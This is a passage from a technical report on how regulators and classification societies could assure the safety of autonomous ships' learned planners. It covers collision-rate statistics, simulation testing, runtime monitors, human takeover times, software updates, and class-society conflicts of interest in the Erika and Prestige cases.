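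Kvinnesland and colleagues also expect many scenarios to come out as medium risk. The analysts should then compare each with the same fault on a ship with a normal crew, and may accept the risk if the two are equivalent. Unlike the earlier comparison with a conventional ship, this one rests on judgement. RBAT can show where a design needs another safeguard, but an administration needs a different kind of evidence to know whether the ship will collide less than 0.005 times a year.

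### How many ship-years without a collision

The most direct evidence is a record of service. Suppose that ships with the new system sail for a total of T ship-years and have no collision. If collisions happen independently at a constant rate λ, the chance of seeing none is

P(no collision) = e^(−λT)

An assessor who wants 95 percent confidence looks for the rate at which a clean record would have only a 5 percent chance. Setting e^(−λT) to 0.05 gives λT = ln(20) = 3.0, so the upper bound on the collision rate is

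λ = 3/T

After 100 ship-years without a collision, the assessor can therefore claim a rate below 0.03 per ship-year. To claim a rate below 0.005, a round figure close to the Aframax rate, the assessor needs 3/0.005, or 600, ship-years without a collision. This is the continuous version of the formula used to work out that hundreds of copies of a valve must be tested. The table applies it to rates from Bužančić Primorac and Parunov and, in the last row, from EMSA.

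| Baseline | Events per ship-year | Ship-years needed with no event |
|---|---|---|
| Tanker collisions and contacts that breach the hull | 0.0012 | 2,500 |
| Aframax tanker collisions, 1990–2003 | 0.0044 | 680 |
| Tanker collisions, 2007 | 0.0065 | 460 |
| Tanker collisions, as assumed in IACS's structural rules | 0.0103 | 290 |
| Groundings of Greek cargo ships, 1995–2005 | 0.0143 | 210 |
| All reported casualties and incidents, European flags | 0.131 | 23 |

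A developer could shorten the test from 2,500 ship-years to 23 just by changing the baseline, although a sailor's broken ankle would count as a failure in the last row.

The test would also fail many ships that are safer than conventional ones. By design, a system whose true rate equals the baseline of 0.005 has only a 5 percent chance of getting through 600 ship-years without a collision. To have an even chance, a system needs a rate of about 0.00116, 4.3 times safer than the baseline. For a 90 percent chance, it would have to be about 28 times safer.

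Allowing a few collisions makes the test fairer but longer.

| Collisions allowed | Ship-years needed to show a rate below 0.005 | How much safer the system must be for an even chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 600 | 4.3 times |
| 1 | 950 | 2.8 times |
| 3 | 1,550 | 2.1 times |
| 10 | 3,390 | 1.6 times |

One ship such as *Genbu* would need about 600 years to complete the shortest of these tests. A fleet of 500 ships could do it in about 14 months. Avikus has more than 500 orders for HiNAS Control, so a product that sells well could reach that fleet size. But HiNAS Control always runs with an officer present, so a clean record would show only that the system and the officer are safe together.

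The fleet also has to run the same software in similar waters throughout. Five hundred ships on the open ocean would provide little evidence about a ship in a crowded strait. If all the ships mishandled the same unusual type of fishing boat, there could be several collisions in a season. The formula treats collisions as independent, so it would then understate the uncertainty.

Assessors could learn faster from events that happen more often, such as passing another ship at less than half a mile, which might occur dozens of times in a year of service. But they would have to show how these events relate to collisions. A planner may pass many ships closely without ever hitting one, and a planner that keeps well clear of everything it detects could still hit a boat it fails to detect.

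### The 1993 argument against relying on tests

Two papers from 1993 explain why the problem gets worse as the target gets stricter. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Ricky Butler and George Finelli, considers targets like the one for airliner flight controls, about one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the rule above, an assessor would need three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Testing a thousand copies at once would still take more than three centuries.

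They also examined two possible shortcuts. A developer can record how the failure rate drops as programmers remove faults, then extend the curve to estimate the final rate. But the target lies so far beyond the data that small differences in the assumed curve greatly change the estimate. Or the developer can have several teams write the program separately and let the versions vote. If two versions each fail once in 10,000 hours and their failures are independent, both should fail in the same hour only once in 100 million hours. But experiments had shown that separate teams tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs, and checking that failures are independent at such low rates takes as much testing as checking the whole system.

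Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They used Bayesian statistics, in which an assessor starts with a degree of belief and revises it as evidence arrives. If the assessor starts with practically no information about the failure rate and then sees T hours without a failure, the chance of another t hours without one is roughly

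T / (T + t)

When t = T, this probability is one half. A fleet that has sailed 600 ship-years without a collision therefore has only an even chance of sailing the next 600 without one, if the record is all the assessor knows. To be much more confident, the assessor needs other strong evidence. Littlewood and Strigini considered the usual sources, including good development practice and experience with similar products, and found none strong enough to make up the shortfall for the strictest targets.

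Ships have a less extreme target. A collision rate of 0.005 per ship-year is about 6 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, hundreds of times more lenient than one failure in a billion hours. Butler and Finelli considered rates below 10⁻⁷ per hour impossible to test. The ship rate is above that threshold, so testing it is slow and expensive but possible in principle, at least for a large fleet. Their 1993 argument still applies in full to the rarest and worst accidents, such as a collision with a crowded passenger ferry.

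### What prior evidence can add

Strigini, Littlewood and others later developed a partial answer, called conservative Bayesian inference. Ordinary Bayesian analysis requires the assessor to state a belief about every possible failure rate, and an optimistic choice can produce almost any conclusion. In the conservative version, the assessor states only one or two beliefs that the evidence can support, then calculates the result using the worst case for everything left unstated. Xingyu Zhao, Strigini and colleagues applied the approach to self-driving cars in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019).

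Suppose the developer designed the ship's system to have no more than 0.0005 collisions per ship-year, ten times better than the baseline. From the design and the tests ashore, the assessor believes with probability θ that it meets this goal. If it does, the least favourable case is a rate of exactly 0.0005. If it does not, the case hardest to tell from a good system is a rate just above 0.005. After T ship-years without a collision, the odds that the ship is at least as safe as the baseline are then no worse than

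θ × e^(−0.0005T) / [(1 − θ) × e^(−0.005T)]

For 95 percent confidence, the odds must reach 19 to 1. Solving for T gives

T = ln[19(1 − θ)/θ] / 0.0045

| Confidence in the design goal before service (θ) | Ship-years needed with no collision |
|---|---|
| 50% | 650 |
| 80% | 350 |
| 90% | 170 |
| 95% | 0 |

An assessor who starts at 50 percent gains nothing over the simple rule of 600. One who starts at 90 percent needs a service record less than a third as long, and one who starts at 95 percent needs none, having already reached the required confidence. Most of the argument is therefore about justifying θ.

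An assessor might defend 90 percent for a steering gear made of familiar parts by pointing to the record of earlier designs, but nobody has such a record for a learned planner. The planner that Müller and colleagues trained broke the rules in more than one in five of the random encounters where they applied, so an assessor could not assume that ordinary training gives a good result. The calculation also keeps the simple rule's assumptions, including that the software does not change and that traffic resembles that of the test period. The evidence for θ must not come from the same ship-years, or the assessor would count them twice.

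### Generating and scoring encounters

Simulation seems an obvious way to fill the gap. If the cargo ship meets ten other vessels a day, it would have about 2.2 million encounters in 600 ship-years. If each took ten seconds to simulate, 100 processors would finish in two and a half days. DNV's *Proving the case for simulation-based testing* argues that real-life tests alone cannot provide the assurance needed, and describes a Norwegian research project in which DNV set out to build a tool for automatic, large-scale simulation tests. DNV sells such services, but the ship-year calculation supports its argument.

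To generate encounters, a tester chooses what to vary, such as the other ship's bearing, speed and distance, and when it turns. The tester can draw these values at random, spread them evenly over the permitted range, or copy them from recorded traffic. Trying every combination soon becomes impossible. Sitorus and colleagues let two other ships change course at up to five points each. If each change were limited to seven values, in steps of 10 degrees between 30 degrees to port and 30 degrees to starboard, there would be 7¹⁰, or about 282 million, combinations for a single starting position.

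Torben and colleagues proposed a way to choose which cases to simulate in *Automatic simulation-based testing of autonomous ships using Gaussian processes and temporal logic* (2022). They wrote requirements for keeping a safe distance, completing the voyage and following the COLREGs in signal temporal logic, which gives each simulation a score that is positive if the ship met the requirement. They then fitted a Gaussian process, a statistical method that estimates the score in untested cases and how uncertain each estimate is.

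Suppose the ship must stay at least 200 metres from a ferry, and the score is the closest distance minus 200. Simulations with the ferry at 10 and 14 knots give scores of 150 and 90. For 12 knots, the Gaussian process might estimate 120 with a standard deviation of 20. The lower limit, two standard deviations below the estimate, is 80. This is positive, so the program can skip simulating this case. For 20 knots, which is far from any tested speed, it might estimate 60 with a standard deviation of 50. The lower limit is −40, so the program simulates that case next and updates all the estimates. It continues until the lower limit is positive for every case or a simulated ship comes within 200 metres of the ferry.

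Torben and colleagues tried this on a collision-avoidance system for a small, fast vessel. The method found failures that would have been hard to find by hand, and for some requirements it covered the whole range of cases in a practical amount of time.

However, this saving depends on the assumption that similar cases have similar results, which a Gaussian process uses to infer the score at 12 knots from the scores at 10 and 14. Engineers rely on the same assumption when they trust a valve between two tested pressures, but it may not hold for a learned planner. If the planner fails only when the ferry travels at between 11.8 and 12.1 knots, the Gaussian process could give a confident prediction that misses the fault. Testers should therefore also run random cases inside the regions predicted to be safe, and check how often the predictions are wrong.

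More recent work has extended the search and expressed further COLREGs requirements in temporal logic, including rule 17, which requires a ship that has the right to hold its course to act eventually if the other ship does not. The searches by Müller and colleagues and Sitorus and colleagues also find failures, but they do not show how often those failures would occur in ordinary traffic.

### From found failures to a collision rate

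Testers can convert such failures into a rate if they know how often each situation occurs in real traffic. Suppose that one crossing ferry in 1,000 fails to give way when it should. Waiting for this to happen in random simulations would waste most of them, so the tester simulates 10,000 encounters with such a ferry and sees ten collisions. The ship collides in 0.1 percent of these encounters, and they make up 0.1 percent of all encounters, so they contribute

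0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001

or one collision per million encounters. With ten encounters a day, the baseline of 0.005 collisions per ship-year is equivalent to about 1.4 per million. If the ship never collided in any other way, it would seem to beat the baseline.

But if one ferry in 200 fails to give way, the same simulations imply five collisions per million encounters, and the ship is more than three times worse than the baseline. More simulations would reduce the uncertainty about the ten collisions, but only observing real traffic can reduce the uncertainty about how often ferries fail to give way. The tester also has to think of the situation before simulating it, just as a team qualifying a valve has to think of the failure mode.

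### Whether the simulated world is close enough

A simulated collision rate also depends on how well the simulator models ships, sensors and people, and it models some of these better than others.

Ship motion is the easiest part to simulate. Naval architects have long modelled how ships turn and stop, and can check a model against sea trials. The check is valid only for the conditions of the trial, so a model that matches a turn in deep, calm water may be wrong in a shallow channel with a strong current. Researchers can fill some of these gaps in a test basin. *Digital-physical testbed for ship autonomy studies in the Marine Cybernetics Laboratory basin* (2025) describes a facility that runs the same control software in simulation and on model ships. One team demonstrated automatic docking there on a model vessel. In another study, Krasowski and colleagues used the simulator to monitor compliance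 with a navigation rule written in temporal logic, and calculated bounds on the compliance score that allow for errors in the model. Such bounds are useful to an assessor because a ship that clears a limit by 20 metres in simulation might still break it at sea if the model could be wrong by 30 metres.

Sensors are harder to simulate. Many tests give the planner the true positions of other ships, perhaps with some random error added. These tests don't measure the detector's performance, and the random errors can make their results badly misleading. If a detector missed each ferry in 10 percent of frames, with each miss independent of the others, it would miss the same ferry in 20 successive frames only once in 10²⁰ encounters. But if one ferry in 1,000 has a shape that the detector never recognises, it will miss 20 frames in a row once in every 1,000 encounters. Both detectors could score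 similarly on a set of single images. A simulator that adds only the first kind of error would almost never produce the accidents that the second kind is much more likely to cause.

Testers can instead generate artificial camera images and feed them to the detector. But the detector's network may respond to details that people do not notice, such as the texture of the water, so it may behave differently on artificial images even when they look realistic to an engineer. Testers can check for this by recreating recorded scenes in the simulator and seeing whether the detector makes the same mistakes on the real and simulated versions. Agreement on ordinary scenes is encouraging, but developers have few recordings of rare scenes to compare, such as low sun behind a small boat in heavy rain.

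The behavior of people on other ships is probably the hardest part to simulate. Recorded tracks show what real crews did, but a replayed ship cannot respond when the cargo ship does something different. A ferry's officer who sees the cargo ship hesitate might slow down, turn, or call on the radio, and each response changes the encounter. Simulated ships make the test too easy for the planner if they always obey the rules, and too hard if they are trained to cause collisions. Many small boats are also missing from the usual traffic records because they do not transmit their position.

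DNV has a separate recommended practice, DNV-RP-0513, for establishing that a simulation model can be trusted for a particular use. The use matters because the same simulator could be good enough to compare two versions of a planner but not nearly good enough to predict a collision rate. In a comparison, the simulator's errors affect both versions and may partly cancel out, unless one version exploits them.

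Checking a predicted collision rate directly would take the hundreds of ship-years of operation that the simulation was meant to replace, but an assessor can check predictions about more common events. If the simulator predicts that the ship will pass within half a mile of another vessel 40 times a year, and the ship does so 80 times in its first year with a crew on board, the simulator is wrong about the traffic or the planner. A count of 40 would be some reason to trust the simulator on ordinary encounters, but less reason to trust it on the rare ones that end in collisions.

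### Dividing the work between simulation and service

Glomsrud (2024), in *Modular assurance of an Autonomous Ferry using Contract-Based Design*, notes that simulation tests are a common way to check autonomous systems, but that assurance also requires formal evidence. The paper covers collision avoidance on an autonomous ferry in transit. It uses contracts between the parts of the system, as DNV's guidance on AI does, and simulation to check whether each part meets its contract. This reduces what the simulator has to model. Testing whether a planner turns in time when the detector reports a ferry at two miles requires a good model of ship motion but no camera images. Tests with real cameras and real ferries are needed to check whether the detector does report ferries at two miles.

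Simulation is the only safe way to test situations in which people could die, as in hardware-in-the-loop tests of dynamic positioning. It is also the only affordable way to repeat an encounter thousands of times with small changes. A single simulated collision can be enough to reject a planner, provided engineers confirm that the encounter is realistic. The absence of collisions is weaker evidence, because it could also result from a gap in the scenarios or an error in the simulator.

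A period of service with a crew on board can show how often difficult encounters happen, how other crews react to the ship, and which objects its sensors miss, all of which the simulator lacks. Developers can then add these observations to the simulator and repeat the tests. If the combined evidence raised an assessor's confidence that the system meets its design goal from 50 to 90 percent, the clean record needed would fall from about 650 ship-years to 170, which a fleet of 100 ships could collect in 20 months. The assessor would have to justify the 90 percent, and no society has published a method for deriving such a figure for a learned planner.

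## What happens to the approval when the software changes or a human must take over?

No society can yet justify high confidence in a learned planner before it enters service. Approvals therefore depend on limits on the planner and on people who can take over from it. An approval also covers only one version of the software, and developers rarely leave software unchanged through a five-year survey cycle.

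### A monitor and a backup around the planner

Engineers often enforce limits of this kind with a design called the Simplex architecture. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes its parts. The primary controller, here the learned planner, runs the system in normal operation, although it may not have been fully verified. A simpler backup controller continuously calculates a safe response to the current situation. When a monitor detects that the system is about to breach a safety limit, a switch gives control to the backup. A society can check the monitor, the switch and the backup with conventional methods, provided none of them uses machine learning.

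*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends this design because neither testing nor verification alone can guarantee that a learned system will meet only situations its developers anticipated. But the monitor's thresholds come partly from that testing, so the monitor may have no threshold for a hazard that testers never found.

Suppose the small cargo ship is heading north at 12 knots, and a ferry two nautical miles to the north-east is heading west at the same speed. The gap closes at 17 knots, so they will collide in about seven minutes. The designers have chosen a 60-degree turn to starboard as the backup manoeuvre and half a mile as the minimum passing distance.

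If the ships travel at equal speeds, they pass at half the distance between them when the turn takes effect. To pass half a mile apart, the ship must finish turning while the ferry is still a mile away. The gap may shrink by 0.28 miles if the turn takes a minute, so the ship must start turning at 1.28 miles. The designers increase this to 1.4 miles to allow for errors in the ferry's measured position.

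Every few seconds the planner proposes a course and speed, and the monitor calculates whether the backup turn would still work if the ship followed the proposal until the next check. At two miles the planner holds its course, and the monitor allows it. If the planner turns at 1.8 miles, the monitor never intervenes. If it is still holding its course at 1.4 miles, about five minutes before the vessels would collide, the switch gives control to the backup, and the ship passes just over half a mile behind the ferry.

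In the traditional version of Simplex, once the backup takes over, it stays in control permanently. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) proposed returning control to the neural network once the danger has passed, and retraining the network during operation so that the backup has to take over less often. They tested this on systems including a small ground rover and an artificial pancreas. Returning control would suit a ship that meets several ferries a day, but retraining at sea would change the planner after its approval.

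A society should also ask how often the backup intervenes. If a planner breaks the rules as often as the one that Müller and colleagues trained, the backup is handling many of the difficult situations, and the owner might be better off with a conventional planner.

### Why a ship often has no safe stop

The backup is easier to design for some vehicles than for others. Fighter aircraft have an automatic ground-avoidance system whose backup is a fixed roll-and-pull manoeuvre. It works well partly because the ground does not move and the sky above is usually empty. A car can normally stop within seconds and stay where it is.

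A ship cannot respond to every fault by stopping. A cargo ship may need several times its own length to stop, and its rudder loses most of its effect as it slows. Wind and current then carry it along unless it has thrusters that can hold its position. It can anchor only where the water is shallow enough, and if it stops in a traffic lane, it obstructs other ships. Stopping is still sometimes the right response, since the COLREGs allow a ship to slow or stop to avoid a collision.

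The 60-degree turn may not be safe either, because there could be a second ship or a shoal to starboard. The monitor would then have to check several manoeuvres against everything nearby, which would make it more complicated and harder to verify. In some designs, the system instead saves the last trajectory the computer found safe and follows it if something goes wrong. At sea that trajectory may not stay safe for long, because other ships keep moving.

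*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) observes that most such monitors check local safety, such as whether the next movement avoids a collision. A series of individually safe turns could still make the voyage unsafe by taking the cargo ship into a prohibited area or leaving it without enough battery charge to reach port.

### When the monitor misses the same ferry

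A monitor that shares the planner's camera detector will miss the same ferries as the planner. Giving the monitor a different sensor, such as radar, could help, but how much depends on what each sensor misses.

Suppose the camera detector misses one vessel in 1,000 and the radar misses one in 100. If the misses were independent, both sensors would miss the same vessel about once in 100,000 encounters. But a small wooden boat can be hard to see and also return a weak radar echo. If the radar misses half of the vessels that the camera misses, both fail once in 2,000 encounters, which is 50 times as often. A society therefore needs to test both sensors on the same difficult vessels, because it cannot calculate how often they fail together from their separate miss rates alone.

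Bureau Veritas defines a "silent failure" as one without errors, alerts or detectable anomalies. It suggests human supervision and alert mechanisms as protections. An alert cannot help with such a failure unless another sensor detects the hazard, so the human supervisor may be the only protection.

*Foundation models on the bridge* (2025) explores using vision-language models, which are trained on images and text together, as a second check to recognise hazards and choose safety manoeuvres. Such a model might recognise a danger that a ferry detector has no category for. But it is itself a learned component, so a society could not verify it the way it would verify a simple backup.

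### How long a person needs to take over

The one-second limit in Bureau Veritas's example covers only how quickly the controls respond to an order. Before giving one, the operator must notice the problem, understand the traffic and decide what to do, which usually takes much longer.

*Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover* (Wróbel, Formela and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 47 master mariners about being called to the bridge. This resembles taking over from an autonomous ship, because the master has not been watching and must quickly work out what is happening. On average, the masters estimated needing 2.9 minutes to reach the bridge and understand the situation in an emergency, and 6.1 minutes for a routine call. For an emergency, nine masters estimated five minutes, and the longest estimates were ten minutes. More experienced masters did not report shorter times.

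These times are recollections from a small sample, and they include the walk to the bridge. Wróbel and colleagues cite other studies that suggest 20 seconds or more for someone already in the control room, which is closer to the situation of an operator ashore.

*Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels* (Veitch, Alsos and colleagues, 2024) tested such operators in a simulator. The 32 participants were either navigators or video gamers. Each supervised one or three vessels and had 20 or 60 seconds to respond. They performed worse when they had less time, supervised three vessels, or lacked decision-support software. Neither group did better overall. Boredom affected participants who monitored passively for 30 minutes instead of five, but it made little difference to their performance. Half an hour is much shorter than a normal watch, though,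 so the experiment provides little evidence about boredom over a whole shift.

In the encounter with the ferry, the ship must start turning at 1.28 miles. If a person has to order the turn, the alarm must sound earlier, to allow for how much closer the vessels get while that person responds.

| Time from alarm to order | Where the figure comes from | Distance to the ferry when the alarm must sound |
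|---|---|---|
| 1 second | Bureau Veritas's limit for the controls | 1.3 miles |
| 20 seconds | Shorter window in the simulator experiment | 1.4 miles |
| 60 seconds | Longer window in the simulator experiment | 1.6 miles |
| 2.9 minutes | Masters' average estimate for emergencies | 2.1 miles |
| 5 minutes | Estimate by nine masters | 2.7 miles |
| 10 minutes | Longest estimate for emergencies | 4.1 miles |

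If the detector first finds the ferry at two miles, the alarm would come slightly too late for an average master resting in a cabin. An operator at a console ashore would have time, provided the alarm sounded promptly and the operator was not busy with another ship. In their most stressful calls, the masters had an average of 8.1 minutes before it would have been too late. Here, the collision itself is only seven minutes away when the detector finds the ferry.

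Research on cars does not provide a takeover time that can be applied directly to ships. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a review of takeover experiments, found average times from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds in different studies, with an overall mean of 2.72 seconds. Drivers generally reacted faster in urgent situations and more slowly when they were occupied with another task. Braking within three seconds may be enough to resolve the problem in a car, but a ship's operator may need longer than that to work out which way to turn.

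There is even less evidence from real autonomous vessels. *Foundation models on the bridge* includes a trial in which five people, all chosen from within the project, took control of a small research vessel in a Norwegian harbour. The researchers interviewed them about awareness, workload and trust. A trial like this helps designers improve a display, but it is far too small to show how often takeovers would fail.

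### What makes a takeover go wrong

How control passes to the operator matters as well as the time available. Wróbel and colleagues asked masters about their most stressful call. Of the 37 who answered, 27 considered the officer's handover effective, but only 18 thought the same of the bridge alarms and messages, and 11 called the alarms ineffective. On a ship with nobody on board, the operator has no officer to ask. A review by Zhang and colleagues found that unsafe human actions cluster around handovers and emergencies, which are when an approval relies most on the operator.

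Long periods without trouble can make supervisors worse at their job. In *Alarm and hand-over concepts for human remote operators of autonomous ships*, Porathe expects one operator to oversee several ships on ocean crossings, seldom intervene, and so lose skills and "ship sense". A more reliable planner could therefore leave its supervisor less able to take over when it fails.

People may also trust the equipment, or their first reading of the situation, for too long. Relying too heavily on a machine is called automation bias. The cargo ship *Priscilla* ran aground off northern Scotland in 2018 even though the officer on watch had received warnings. Bureau Veritas wants operators to train regularly on the system's limits, cross-check critical outputs, and have their reliance on the system monitored. These measures are sensible, but Bureau Veritas sets no test that an operator must pass. A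 society could require a test that inserts planner mistakes into simulator exercises and records how many the operator catches in time. The test should also count unnecessary interventions, because an operator who overrides a good manoeuvre can create a new danger.

Takeover from shore also needs a working data link. MARIN, a Dutch maritime research institute, studied remotely operated inland vessels and considers total loss of the link a critical concern. If a vessel has no reliable fallback, such as an autonomous mode that can hold a safe position or track, MARIN wants a competent operator to stay in the wheelhouse. A remote operator therefore cannot replace the backup controller, because the ship may need the backup when the link is down.

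IMO recognises that an approval can depend on the operator's workload. It gives the example of a remote operations centre approved to control one ship. If the company adds a second ship, the administration may have to review the assumptions behind the approval, even though the software hasn't changed.

### When a retrained planner needs a new approval

When DNV (2023) launched its guidance on AI, it warned that a certificate normally valid for three to five years "could be invalidated with each collected data point". This applies only to software that keeps learning in service. A planner with frozen weights can collect data for years and behave the same way until the developer installs a retrained version. The guidance documents differ on what should happen then.

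| Document | What prompts a new check | What the check involves |
|---|---|---|
| IMO: MASS Code | Major modifications, including updates that may affect the compatibility, security or stability of software | An additional survey, and a partial repeat of the risk assessment if the concept of operations changes |
| Bureau Veritas: NI692 | More sensitive data, a more complex system, new regulations, a new operating environment, or significantly worse performance | A reassessment of risk, bias and impact if the society requires it; a new approval if the operational context changes |
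| DNV: guidance on AI | Any change to the system | Updated evidence, and a fresh look at the risks and requirements |

A retrained planner could satisfy IMO's provisions and still manoeuvre differently from the old one. The concept of operations must be reviewed after any software change, but it may need no correction if the new planner does the same job in the same waters. The new version may also be compatible, secure and stable, in the sense that the software never crashes, yet turn later for ferries. An administration can close this gap by treating every retrained planner as a major modification, which is reasonable because new weights can alter any manoeuvre.

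Bureau Veritas wants every update to go through each stage of development again, with new evaluation and validation reports. In its example, a company retrains a detector to find small vessels at night and in moderate fog, tells the operators eight days before the update, and installs it in twelve and a half minutes. But Bureau Veritas explicitly calls for a new approval only if the change affects the operational context, so a society might not see the reports until the new detector is already at sea.

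DNV proposes repeating the assurance continuously, or at least whenever the system changes. It now describes this as monitoring the system in real time, updating the evidence and re-evaluating the risks. The principle is sound, but a developer who updates the software every month would need 60 rounds of assurance in five years. DNV's announcements do not specify how much evidence each round needs, or who would suspend the approval if the evidence fell short. ABS has not announced which changes would require a new approval under APExS-auto, the framework it approved in principle.

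An update also interrupts the service record, since ship-years with the old version are weak evidence about the new one. Tests ashore can replace some of that evidence, but the society should compare the versions encounter by encounter, not just by average score. Suppose the old planner fails in 20 of 10,000 simulated encounters and the new one in 10. The new planner fails half as often, but if six of its failures are in encounters that the old one handled correctly, the update has introduced six failures that operators used to the old planner's weaknesses would not expect.

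### What frozen weights leave unsolved

Freezing the weights keeps the planner on board the same as the one the society tested, but it also preserves the planner's faults. If a dangerous fault appears on one ship, the developer must leave the fault in place, restrict where the ships may sail, or install a new version that needs new evidence.

A ship's surroundings and equipment can change even if its planner does not. A port may open a new ferry route, or a wind farm may push fishing boats into the ship's usual lane. Salt may cloud a camera, or an engineer may replace it with one that shows colours differently. The developer might also update the detector but not the planner. If the new detector detects ferries earlier but estimates their speeds less accurately, the planner receives inputs unlike those in its training and may behave differently, although its weights are identical.

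Bureau Veritas asks companies to monitor both the incoming data and the accuracy of the outputs for such drift. Changes in the data are fairly easy to spot, because a computer can compare this month's traffic density or image brightness with the training data. A loss of accuracy is harder to measure without the correct answers. IMO's annual surveys can include operational records, which might show that the crew are taking over more often. But a ferry route that opens just after one survey could go unexamined for a year unless the company reports it.

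### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a possible model for routine updates. Under a 2022 law, the maker of a medical device can ask the agency to approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. For AI, the agency's guidance calls for a description of the planned changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their risks and benefits. The maker can then make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the protocol. Any other significant change goes through the usual review.

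A plan for the ferry detector might let the developer add images of small wooden boats and retrain the network, but not change the cameras or the operating area. The society would keep a secret set of test images. A new version would have to find more small boats without getting worse at finding anything else, and the ship would keep the old version ready in case of trouble. A flag state could probably try this now, because the MASS Code lets an administration accept an alternative approval process. It would need to agree with the society on which updates still required a survey.

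One objection is that repeated attempts make a test easier to pass. Suppose an inadequate version has a 5 percent chance of passing by luck. If the developer tries ten such versions, each on a fresh set of images, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 0.40

or 40 percent. The plan should therefore limit the number of attempts and make the developer report the failures. Small losses can also accumulate. If each update may be half a percentage point worse at finding some type of vessel, ten updates could lose five points, so the society should compare each version with the one it originally approved as well as with the previous one.

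The medical comparison is also weaker for planners than for detectors. Many of the FDA's AI devices analyse scans, which specialists can usually label with the right answer before the test. A person can likewise label a photograph of a ferry for a detector, but a planner's encounters often have no agreed right manoeuvre. Without one, the developer and the society cannot write a pass mark in advance, and the society would have to review each retrained planner individually.

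## Can a body paid by those it inspects be trusted to withhold approval?

A society that reviews every retrained planner may have to turn down the same customer several times. That customer chose the society, pays its fees and can take the next ship to another society. Testing protects other ships only if the society can afford to risk losing those fees by rejecting a planner that fails.

### Who chooses and who pays

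A shipowner or equipment maker picks a society and signs a contract with it. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 391/2009* (2009) calls on societies to "compete with each other while providing equal levels of safety". They can compete for contracts on price, speed and service, but a society can also win business by being easier to satisfy.

The regulation allows a society to charge ordinary inspection fees but limits its ties to industry. Shipowners, shipbuilders and equipment makers may not control a society, and a society may not depend substantially on one company for its revenue. It also may not survey a ship if it has business, personal or family links to the owner or operator.

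Some societies also sell other services to the firms they assess. ABS is a non-profit, but a for-profit subsidiary has sold computer analyses of hulls to shipowners. DNV sells hardware-in-the-loop tests. ABS is studying an unmanned bridge with Avikus, the maker of HiNAS Control, and the partners may later ask ABS to approve a design that it helped to shape. The European ban on business links covers only owners and operators, so it would not apply to a society's work with a company that only makes navigation systems.

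### The *Erika*

The tanker *Erika* broke in two in heavy weather off Brittany in December 1999, carrying 30,884 tonnes of heavy fuel oil. The oil reached several hundred kilometres of coast. The Italian society RINA had classed the ship and also inspected it on behalf of Malta, the flag state, according to France's highest court for such cases (Cour de cassation, 2012). *Judicial Developments in the Erika Case* (La Mattina, 2016) explains that RINA renewed the ship's class in November 1999 despite notes on file about substantial corrosion in a ballast tank.

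Experts appointed by the French courts concluded that corrosion had made the internal structure of the ballast tanks collapse. They thought RINA should have been able to detect the corrosion during its 1999 surveys, according to the insurer ITIC. In 2008 a Paris criminal court convicted RINA of causing pollution through negligence. According to the French government's summary of the judgment, in the IOPC Funds' *Sinistres dont le Fonds de 1992 a eu à connaître* (2008), RINA had renewed the certificate under commercial pressure and without properly measuring the thickness of the steel. The owner and the manager had cut back repairs to save money.

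The court fined RINA €375,000, the maximum. It also ordered RINA, two individuals and the oil company Total to pay €192 million in damages between them. RINA argued that it shared Malta's immunity from foreign courts. The trial court disagreed because it considered classification a private service to the owner. The appeal court considered classification a public service that would normally carry immunity, but held that RINA had waived it by taking part in the proceedings. The Cour de cassation upheld that result in 2012.

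RINA's other defence rested on an international convention that directs claims for oil spills to the registered shipowner. The Cour de cassation accepted that the convention can protect a classification society, but ruled that RINA had lost that protection by acting recklessly. La Mattina argues that the French courts wanted more parties to pay, and did not fully assess whether RINA's conduct caused the accident.

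### The *Prestige*

ABS classed the tanker *Prestige* from its launch in 1976 until it sank off Spain in November 2002, spilling about 63,000 tons of oil, according to gCaptain's *ABS Cleared in ‘Prestige’ Liability Suit* (2012). Spain sued ABS in New York for more than a billion dollars. The Second Circuit's appeal ruling, *Reino de España v. American Bureau of Shipping* (2012), shows in unusual detail how a society handles doubts about a ship.

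In 1998 a surveyor recommended downgrading the recorded condition of some ballast tanks so that surveyors would examine them every year. ABS did not follow the advice, but these were not the tanks that later failed. Spain also alleged that in 2000 supervisors in Dubai failed to support a surveyor who wanted to be stricter about the ship's condition in a dispute with its operators.

After the *Erika* sank, ABS proposed stricter rules for old tankers and said societies needed to impose them "immediately". Other societies rejected some of the proposals and postponed or weakened others, and ABS introduced none of them on its own. The proposal to require two surveyors at major surveys took effect on 1 July 2001, six weeks after the *Prestige*'s last major survey. The ruling does not examine why ABS waited, but a society that tightens its rules alone risks losing shipowners to its rivals.

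ABS renewed the ship's certificate after that survey. ABS headquarters had received a summary of the steel measurements, but not the full report. The fatal damage began in a tank that the surveyor did not inspect at the final annual survey in May 2002. Seven months earlier, after a failure on another tanker, ABS investigators had recommended inspecting such tanks every year.

An ABS subsidiary that sold hull analyses had examined two tankers built to essentially the same plans as the *Prestige*. ABS did not pass the results to the surveyors of the *Prestige*, whose owners never bought an analysis. ABS's chief surveyor testified that the results applied only to the ship analysed, because cargo, route and water temperature all affect how a hull ages. Spain also claimed that the captain of the *Prestige* had faxed a warning about grave structural problems in August 2002, but he had addressed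 it to the subsidiary, and Spain had no evidence that it reached ABS. Keeping sales and inspection in separate companies can reduce a conflict of interest, but it can also keep safety information from the inspectors.

Spain lost its case against ABS. The trial judge ruled that ABS owed Spain no legal duty. The appeal court left that question open and held that Spain had too little evidence that ABS officials in the United States had been reckless. Spain had conceded that ordinary negligence would not be enough. The court therefore did not decide whether the surveys were adequate, but it did find that following industry practice counted strongly in ABS's favour. A society that waits for its competitors before tightening a rule can thus both keep its customers and improve its legal defence.

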